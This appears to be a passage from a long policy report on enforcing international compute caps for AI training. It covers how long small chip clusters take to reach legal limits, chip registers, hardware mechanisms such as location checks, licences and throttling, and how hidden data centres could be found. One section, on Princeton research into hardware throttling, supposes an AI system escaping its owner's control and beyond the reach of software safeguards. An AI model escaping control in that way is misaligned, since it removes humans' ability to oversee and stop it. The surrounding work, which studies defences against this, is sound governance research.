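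The 16-chip limit is meant to make an illegal run impractically slow. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of peak perform 6.4 × 10^15. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years, assuming that the chips run day and night and that the group never replaces them.

Many developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. Scher and colleagues base their calculation on 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of peak speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic.

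| Time for 16 H100s to reach | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40 per cent of peak | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 40 per cent of peak | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 8-bit, 50 per cent of peak | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |

The draft treaty counts every 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer could not lower its official total by using less precise arithmetic, but it would reach that total sooner. Nvidia's newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed again. If 4-bit training worked well enough, the equivalent of 16 H100s in those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year on the optimistic assumptions.

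The middle column is the most awkward for MIRI because it shows that a group with unmonitored chips would need between ten weeks and six months to break the limit on post-training existing models. A determined group could wait that long. Starting from a published model is also the sensible way to get a capable one, since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The memory of 16 chips would rule out some methods for the largest models, but the hardware limit is still much better at preventing people from training new models than from improving existing ones.

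MIRI has anticipated that groups might get around the limit by buying chips with more memory, so a cluster also counts as too large if its total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100, so a group could keep only nine H200s.

A small group with one or two eight-chip servers could therefore keep them at home under MIRI's rules, though it would have to ask permission for any run above 10^22 FLOP. With a third server in the same building, it would need a monitored facility. Aguirre's training cap would not affect such a group.

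Neither proposal would restrict the owner of a gaming computer. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so on the 16-bit assumptions a single PC would need two to eight years to reach even 10^22 FLOP. Read literally, though, the rule on clusters would cover a gaming café with roughly 50 to 160 machines. Better methods could also eventually make ordinary computers matter much more.

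### Registering the chips that already exist

Companies had installed millions of AI chips before anyone drafted these rules. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. The country would also submit a register of the chips' type, number, location and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so owners could not write off chips and keep them.

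Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners. A business with three or four servers might have to move them to a bigger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could compel the move through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, although it would be much simpler and new chips will soon outnumber those now in use, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A few thousand existing H100s, if left unmonitored, could train a prohibited model in about a week.

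They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. They expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For chips outside any cluster, they ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. A complete inventory within four months looks optimistic, given how little Nvidia seems to have known about its sales to Megaspeed.

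Scher and colleagues would move the chips because, they argue, present chips are not secure enough to report on themselves, and reliable remote monitoring would need perhaps two to five more years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, also concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters on the chips that count their operations. Aguirre is more hopeful, and thinks the relevant chips already contain what a first version of his plan needs. MIRI's plan can start before this is settled because inspectors could begin with visits and cameras, though these methods would be much more intrusive than a meter.

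### The "eight GPUs"

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit than the one in MIRI's treaty: eight of the most advanced GPUs (graphics processing units) of 2024. GPUs include both the H100 and gaming cards. Readers often take the suggestion to mean that Yudkowsky and Soares would ban anyone from owning nine gaming cards, or that they believe nine GPUs are enough to build a superintelligence.

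Monitoring would begin at that figure. Keeping nine such chips unmonitored in a garage would be illegal, but their owner could still use them for permitted purposes in a declared facility. The most advanced GPUs of 2024 were data-centre chips such as the H100, not gaming cards.

The authors also did not choose eight as the smallest number that could be dangerous. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website calls it a "clearly-safe limit" and doubles it to 16, which it describes as likely to be safe "for some time yet". Scher and colleagues kept the limit at 16 but say it might have to come down to eight.

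### Does more compute mean more danger?

These caps all use compute as a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler give the most careful defence of doing so. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Cheating is also difficult, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a less capable model. Hiding the size of a large run is much harder than training a model to do badly on a particular test.

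Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because they think the two are only loosely related at every step. More compute generally reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss usually brings better abilities, though some abilities appear suddenly and a few have got worse with scale. Greater ability usually brings more risk, but risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

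The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a harsher criticism in 2024. She questioned whether compute is a good measure of risk at all and warned that any threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine, and would base most restrictions on tests of those models. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since its threshold creates only a presumption of risk.

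This reply defends the EU's law well but a cap poorly. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light duties, and that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds. MIRI proposes the strictest requirement possible, at a threshold that many existing models already exceed. Heim and Koessler would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but a cap would prevent developers from training the models they would need to test to find this out.

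Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly. They propose limiting compute instead because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by then it may be too late. This is a reasonable argument if a single mistake could be irreversible. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility will mostly see a cap that stops start-ups and universities from building a great many harmless models. Better data on compute would not settle this disagreement, which depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is.

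Computing power has become a somewhat weaker proxy for capability since 2024. Grok 4, for example, failed to pull clearly ahead of smaller rivals. Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 per cent. That advice now looks dated, because developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft and the EU's law both count post-training.

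Compute is least useful as a guide to danger when the model is a biological one. Specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold 2 generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Someone might misuse such a tool to help design a pathogen, which would not require superintelligence. MIRI's draft, which encourages narrow scientific applications, would require a permit for a biological model that used 10^23 FLOP but not for one that used less than 10^22. Both models would fall far below Aguirre's limit.

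Governments could set a lower threshold for biology. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a lower threshold makes sense for specialised biological models. Data quality matters much more for these models than for chatbots, and researchers have not established that more compute reliably makes them more capable. Many laboratories could afford to train one, so a threshold low enough to cover the dangerous models would also cover the work of many ordinary biologists.

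## Can chips enforce the rules themselves?

MIRI's treaty would need inspectors because today's chips cannot reliably report on their own use. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed many hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report on its use or restrict it. Some would show where a chip is or what it has computed, and others would slow it down or switch it off. No chip buyer today has to accept any of them except location checking, which does the least to stop a company from training a dangerous model in its own country.

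### Where is the chip?

The most promising way to locate a chip is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it and sends back the signature. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the owner cannot have prepared it beforehand because the number is unpredictable.

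Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal had to go there and back, so physics limits the chip's distance from the landmark to about 1,500 kilometres. If the signal went by optical fibre all the way, the estimated maximum falls to about 1,000 kilometres, because light travels through fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed.

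If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China, because even the island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres away. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to reach a landmark there in under a millisecond to rule out China. The method is better at identifying a chip's country than its building, because every tenth of a millisecond of delay in the chip or the network adds 15 kilometres to the possible distance.

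A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a deliberately slow reply would give a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that signal timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

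*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared signal timing with other ways of tracking chips. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and the other kinds of geolocation all fell short on security, and some had other faults. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

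They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The result is strong, but it depends on the scenarios covering how smugglers really behave. Feldgoise says signal timing has serious limitations and still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

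One limitation is that a chip can't reply if it is switched off, broken, packed in a crate or cut off from the internet. A successful check shows roughly where a chip was at that moment, while a failed one shows only that someone needs to explain why the chip didn't reply. If 5,000 chips sold to one customer all stop replying in the same week, investigators have a good lead, but they still don't know where the chips are.

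A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The problem is worse for limits on domestic private developers, because an American company's chips in Ohio would pass every location check, whatever they were training.

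Hoefer also argues that tracking chips is not feasible at scale, but later evidence weakens this objection. Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said of chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Less than three weeks later, it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers. The software collects measurements that include network delay, signs them with a certificate built into each chip and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*.

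It is less clear how well such checks would work against someone determined to cheat. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key and have another computer reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but a working system would have to distinguish between millions of chips.

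### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would limit a chip even if a smuggler disconnected it to avoid location checks. The chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, which is a message, signed by a regulator, that permits a certain amount of computing. The owner could deliver the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the regulator issued another licence.

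James Petrie has published the most detailed design for building such a switch into a chip, according to Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, in his review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that includes it, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and counts the allowance down as the chip computes.

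Each block takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against tampering.

Nobody has built a working prototype for this purpose, though products based on similar ideas are on the market. Intel, for example, has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The research organisation RAND has described a scheme that would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. At that rate, 758 H100s, the threshold in the November export rule, would do the work of about eight running at full performance.

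This mechanism could restrain a company in its own country, because the government could refuse to renew its licences, but the government would first have to know what the company was doing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed performs 10^26 operations in about a month, whether it is training one enormous model or answering customers' questions, so a regulator could not distinguish the two from a count of operations alone. H100s already contain counters for their operations, but these are for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software, or firmware.

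### Limits on connections

Sastry and colleagues discuss limits on fast connections between chips. These limits could hold back large training runs without stopping other work, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange results often, while a running copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips.

One proposal, from a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit a chip's links outside its authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. H100s have fast links within a group, but no chip yet restricts links outside it. Ansari found no published calculation of what limit would stop frontier training but still allow other kinds of supercomputing.

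A rough calculation suggests that such a limit would already fail to constrain smaller models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabyte-per-second link can carry in 20 seconds. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about that size, were spread across several countries and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Sending a trillion-parameter model over the same link would take more than half an hour, so the limit might still hamper frontier developers unless they split each exchange among many links.

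### Checking what a company says it trained

A government could also let companies connect their chips freely and check afterwards how they used them. Yonadav Shavit has proposed a method for this. During training, the chip's firmware would save the model's parameters from time to time and compute a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes. The developer could hand over the hashes without revealing the model. The developer would also keep a record of the training data and how it trained the model.

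Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips and check that the hashes matched the training runs the developer had declared. They could also repeat part of the training from one saved copy of the model to see whether it produced the next saved copy. A successful check would show that the computing went into the declared model, and a hash that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. But the method cannot reveal training on chips the inspectors don't know about.

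The inspectors and the developer would need to agree on neutral computers for the repeat, since the developer will not want to hand over its model and the inspectors cannot rely on the developer's machines. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but found them too inefficient for training runs. He left secure and efficient protocols to future work, and Ansari still classes the idea as research.

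In the most ambitious design, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and several colleagues propose placing a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out. It could count operations across a whole run without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, produce evidence that a developer had followed a rule, and enforce licences. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip.

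Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. High physical security could take several years to achieve. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

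In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sees such devices as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. Developers could publish models freely, and the chips would monitor how people used them. Gomes also suggests capping the computing power available to anyone who has not proved what they are running. But he cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples and less than 20 cents of computing were enough to undermine a model's safety training. The experiment is a good argument against relying on control of the models, and an equally good one against the cap, which would have to be impractically low to prevent such a small change. Many people would also be able to avoid the cap by making the change on a gaming computer with no guarantee processor.

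### Slowing a chip while it runs

All the mechanisms so far assume that the danger comes from the chip's owner. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two co-authors at Princeton, 2026) also addresses the danger of an AI system that escapes its owner's control. Software safeguards may not contain such a system, because it runs on the same computer. The researchers would put the control in the chip's circuits, where no software could reach it. They would also avoid switching off the whole chip, because that would interrupt harmless work.

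Researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, running typical calculations from language models. They reduced various resources in steps, down to an eighth of normal, and measured how much the chip slowed. The four controls that worked best were all on the chip's own fast memory: its size, its delay, its data rate and how often the processing units can read from it.

With a smaller memory, the model processed prompts up to 80 per cent more slowly but generated answers at almost the same speed. A longer delay slowed generation by 80 per cent and barely affected prompt processing, so an operator could choose which activity to slow. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100, and the extra circuitry was negligible.

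Nobody has built the chip, and the main experiments covered running a model, not training one. Slowing a dangerous system to a fifth of its speed would give people more time to respond but would not make it safe. Someone must also notice the danger, a task the researchers leave to others. They assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits.

### The most useful mechanisms are the least ready

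Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, including several that need no change to the chip, on a four-point scale of technical readiness. Some appear more than once because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing records; recognising AI training from a cluster's activity; measuring electricity use; analysing trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud customers; export controls; reporting under compute thresholds |
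| Near-term | Customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registers; reports based on existing chip security; limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | Secure counters on the chip; checking of training runs; FlexHEG; off-switches and licences in hardware |
| Speculative | Limits on connections built into the chip; training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

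Every method usable now depends on people to keep records, inspect sites or refuse customers. A treaty between rivals would need stronger evidence than a company's own records, and the mechanisms that could provide it, such as secure counters and checks on training runs, still need years of work. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If the companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

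The ratings come from one author, Ansari, who relied on published work rather than tests and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They date from April 2026, before Nvidia required location checks of anyone. Some ratings for methods already in use may be generous. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

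### Tampering and abuse

Critics often object that owners can tamper with any of these devices. Ansari replies that a device need not be perfect if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules. A company that wants to save money will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and similar protections can address. States have laboratories that could attack the hardware, but doing this chip by chip in a large data centre would be too slow to be practical and would tend to leave evidence for inspectors. Ansari is more worried that a state might corrupt the design or the factory, weakening a whole production run.

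This is convincing for a frontier company, which would have to defeat the protection on many thousands of chips without an employee or inspector finding out. It is less convincing for a small group, which might need to defeat it on only 16. The security features in H100s also offer limited help, because they are meant to protect cloud customers and do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it.

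Critics also worry that the devices would create new security holes. Critics raised the same concern in the 1990s about the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Hoefer warns that attackers could manipulate tracking features, use them to find sensitive sites, or route location signals through other networks. Rerouting the signals would not fool a timing check, because a detour only adds delay. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, responds to the worry about new holes by saying that location software uses security functions the chips already have. Companies would run the checks themselves and inform the government only after confirming a diversion.

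That answer doesn't help with licences. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip, and Petrie's design fixes the matching public key permanently in the hardware, so chips already sold would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key. An attack that disabled the licensing office could also shut down lawful data centres when their licences expired.

A government that can refuse licences might abuse that power to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Requiring unanimity would let one hostile government shut everyone down, and under majority rule several governments could still act together against one country's industry. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail, including what should happen when a government fails to reply.

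### Foreign buyers, cost and old chips

Foreign buyers have reason to distrust chips that another country can track or disable. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be back doors, which Nvidia denies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that Nvidia objects to both back doors and tracking because it fears losing overseas customers.

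Supporters of the Chip Security Act can fairly answer that it requires neither a back door nor a remote switch. Buyers also have few alternatives to American chips for now. On ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria put the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China at around a million H100-equivalents in October 2026, and the American stock at more than 30 million. A remote switch would be harder to defend. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is probably infeasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. American developers have weaker grounds to object, since they would be answering to their own government.

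Location checks would cost little compared with the chips. Ansari cites a need for several dozen landmarks, and IAPS estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the release price of 30 H100s. That budget would not pay for many investigators, so the full cost is surely higher, but it would have to be far higher to matter beside the price of the chips. Hoefer worries about the burden on law-abiding companies, which would have to install the system and deal with false alarms while smugglers found ways around it. The cost of FlexHEG is harder to judge because nobody knows how much it would slow the chips.

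The hardest problem is the chips already in use. A software update can add location checks to some of them. TRT World reported that Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the two previous generations. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version of the Chip Security Act that would require location checks within 180 days, a deadline that only a software update could meet. But owners who want to hide their chips can choose not to install the update.

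No update can add Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG enclosure to existing chips. Companies will replace their old chips over several years, but small groups could keep using the ones that remain. More than 30 million H100-equivalents would be enough for nearly two million clusters at MIRI's 16-chip limit. Chips without the new features would also become more attractive to anyone who wants to hide what they are doing, so a government that required the features would still have to register the old chips and send people to count them.

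## Could a hidden AI project be found?

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. A developer that wanted to break a cap on training could leave some chips off the register and run them in an undeclared building. The caps a government could enforce therefore depend on how large such a site can grow before anyone notices it.

### Three tasks of unequal difficulty

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks. An authority must keep monitored chips within the rules, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, ask how little compute a violation can require before each task becomes impossible.

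Monitored chips are the easiest to control because the authority knows where they are. It can put cameras in the building, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared training. If it still has doubts, it can cut the power. A lower cap gives the authority more owners to watch and raises its costs, but it doesn't make any single chip harder to check.

New chips come from a handful of factories. An authority could follow each chip from TSMC's production line to a declared data centre, and in the worst case it could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced chips today. Even if that changed, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

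Hidden chips are a harder problem, as undeclared sites were for nuclear inspectors. A smaller site has fewer features that give it away and is easier to mistake for an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap comes down. If governments managed to track every new chip, they would need to search only once, for chips sold before the tracking began.

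This probably makes monitoring and tracking sound too easy. Koopmanschap and Barten assume governments have put all the measures in place, and they leave out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles. Ansari rated several of the measures as still needing research, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents past a simpler control. But the order of difficulty seems right, since an authority can switch off any chip it has found.

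Planners have paid less attention to finding hidden projects than to the other tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and two of them, Aguirre's plan and the Compute Pause Button, include no measure for finding hidden sites.

### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the most visible sign of an AI data centre is its cooling equipment.

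| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | As for 10,000, on a larger scale | The largest cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
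| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because the chips fit in about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment that normally serves a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips stands out less because it needs only the kind of chiller found on a hospital roof. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and need only air-conditioning units similar to those that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

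The evidence that satellites can find the larger sites is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range, and a better program might lower it further. The perfect score above 10 megawatts doesn't show how many warehouses the program would mistake for data centres if someone ran it on a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence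 agencies may do better.

Some large sites are hard to recognise even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centres notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as designers pack more power into the same space.

The amount of computing that fits in a 10-megawatt building is also rising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a building that satellites and classifiers could detect as well as they can now would hold ten times as many H100-equivalents in about five years.

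Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. In January 2026, the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). But the mine is one of the largest in the country, and its owner was not hiding it.

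### How many of the world's chips has anyone located?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips could be missing. The figures are in H100-equivalents, which they simply call chips. Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

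Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips are good enough to rank the big cloud companies but far too coarse to reveal a hidden data center, because Epoch AI does not trace individual chips to their owners. Its *Methodology* describes how it divides Nvidia's sales among customers, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates of what each customer bought, and the customers' own spending. Epoch AI puts Google's stock of its own TPU chips at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference, 1.4 million, is 140 times the size of a 10,000-chip site.

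Counting errors can also be as large as the number of missing chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Even a perfect list of owners might not expose a hidden project, because a company known to own 500,000 chips could keep 10,000 of them at an undisclosed site.

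Finding the buildings that house AI chips is a separate task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that by November 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that uses mostly public sources, had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. By September 2026 its coverage had risen to 44 per cent across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage therefore roughly tripled in a year, while the world's stock of chips was growing quickly.

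Most of the remaining chips are probably not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI looks mainly for the biggest sites, especially those that opened in 2024 or later. The 96 sites in its *Data Centers* have an average capacity of about 157 megawatts before cooling, and Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts could together have a significant amount of compute.

Epoch AI's success in finding data centres is limited evidence that it could find those of a developer trying to hide, because its searches usually start with something public, such as a company announcement or a news story. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. If the project had been secret, they would not have known which county to search.

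### What fits below the limit of detection

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it reaches MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in just under three days. The table gives the same calculation for other sites and thresholds. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times.

| H100s at the site | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's ban) |
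|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP looks enforceable on these figures, because a developer with 10,000 hidden H100s would need eight years to reach it. In practice, the authority would have to find sites closer to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say *A Narrow Path*, the plan Aguirre endorses, also sets a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s. That is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, roughly the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, so the authority might miss a well-concealed site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although those at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

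A site with 1,000 H100s might look like a supermarket from outside, but it could exceed MIRI's cap once a month. A site with 100 could exceed the cap within a year, and MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about four weeks. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times the size of the 16-chip cluster that MIRI would allow to go unmonitored. An authority enforcing MIRI's limits would therefore need other ways to find violators.

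A developer violating the limits with a secret 10,000-chip site would not rival OpenAI, which was using about 170 times as much compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But it could still complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about nine days. Experiments would take more time, though less if the developer copied published methods.

### Employees, suppliers and electricity bills

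Most research on hidden AI projects is about states that might cheat on a treaty. A private developer has fewer ways to hide a project. Unlike a hostile government, a company in Ohio can't close the airspace above it to survey aircraft or tell power companies not to cooperate, and investigators with a court order could obtain its electricity bills.

Those bills would be most useful for finding large sites. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when they are empty. Cold stores, some factories and the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified also draw steady power. Investigators could tell these apart from data centres by visiting every customer with a steady 10-megawatt load, but there would be too many customers drawing 100 kilowatts to visit them all.

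A site that generates its own power would not show up in utility records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. A start-up could hardly obtain such a reactor, so a private company would more likely use gas turbines. In the United States these require an air-quality permit, and Epoch AI uses permits as one of its sources for finding data centres.

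Sales records can be useful whatever the size of the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, could work even if a developer split its project among small clusters. Suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could also provide evidence. But sales records can be poor, as the Megaspeed case showed, and records of second-hand sales are likely to be worse.

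Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including whistleblowers, spies and accidental leaks, as highly feasible and available in less than a year. Human sources are probably more useful against a company than against a state, because a company can sue an employee who talks but cannot imprison them. Extending the reward in the Senate's whistleblower bill from chip exports to illegal AI training would give technicians, electricians and researchers a reason to come forward.

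Informants are less likely to expose the smallest projects. A site with 100 chips needs few staff, and if they all believe in what they are doing, none of them may want the reward. A project could also finish before an investigation opens, since 1,000 H100s could complete two runs of 10^24 FLOP in the 60 days that the Senate bill allows for opening one.

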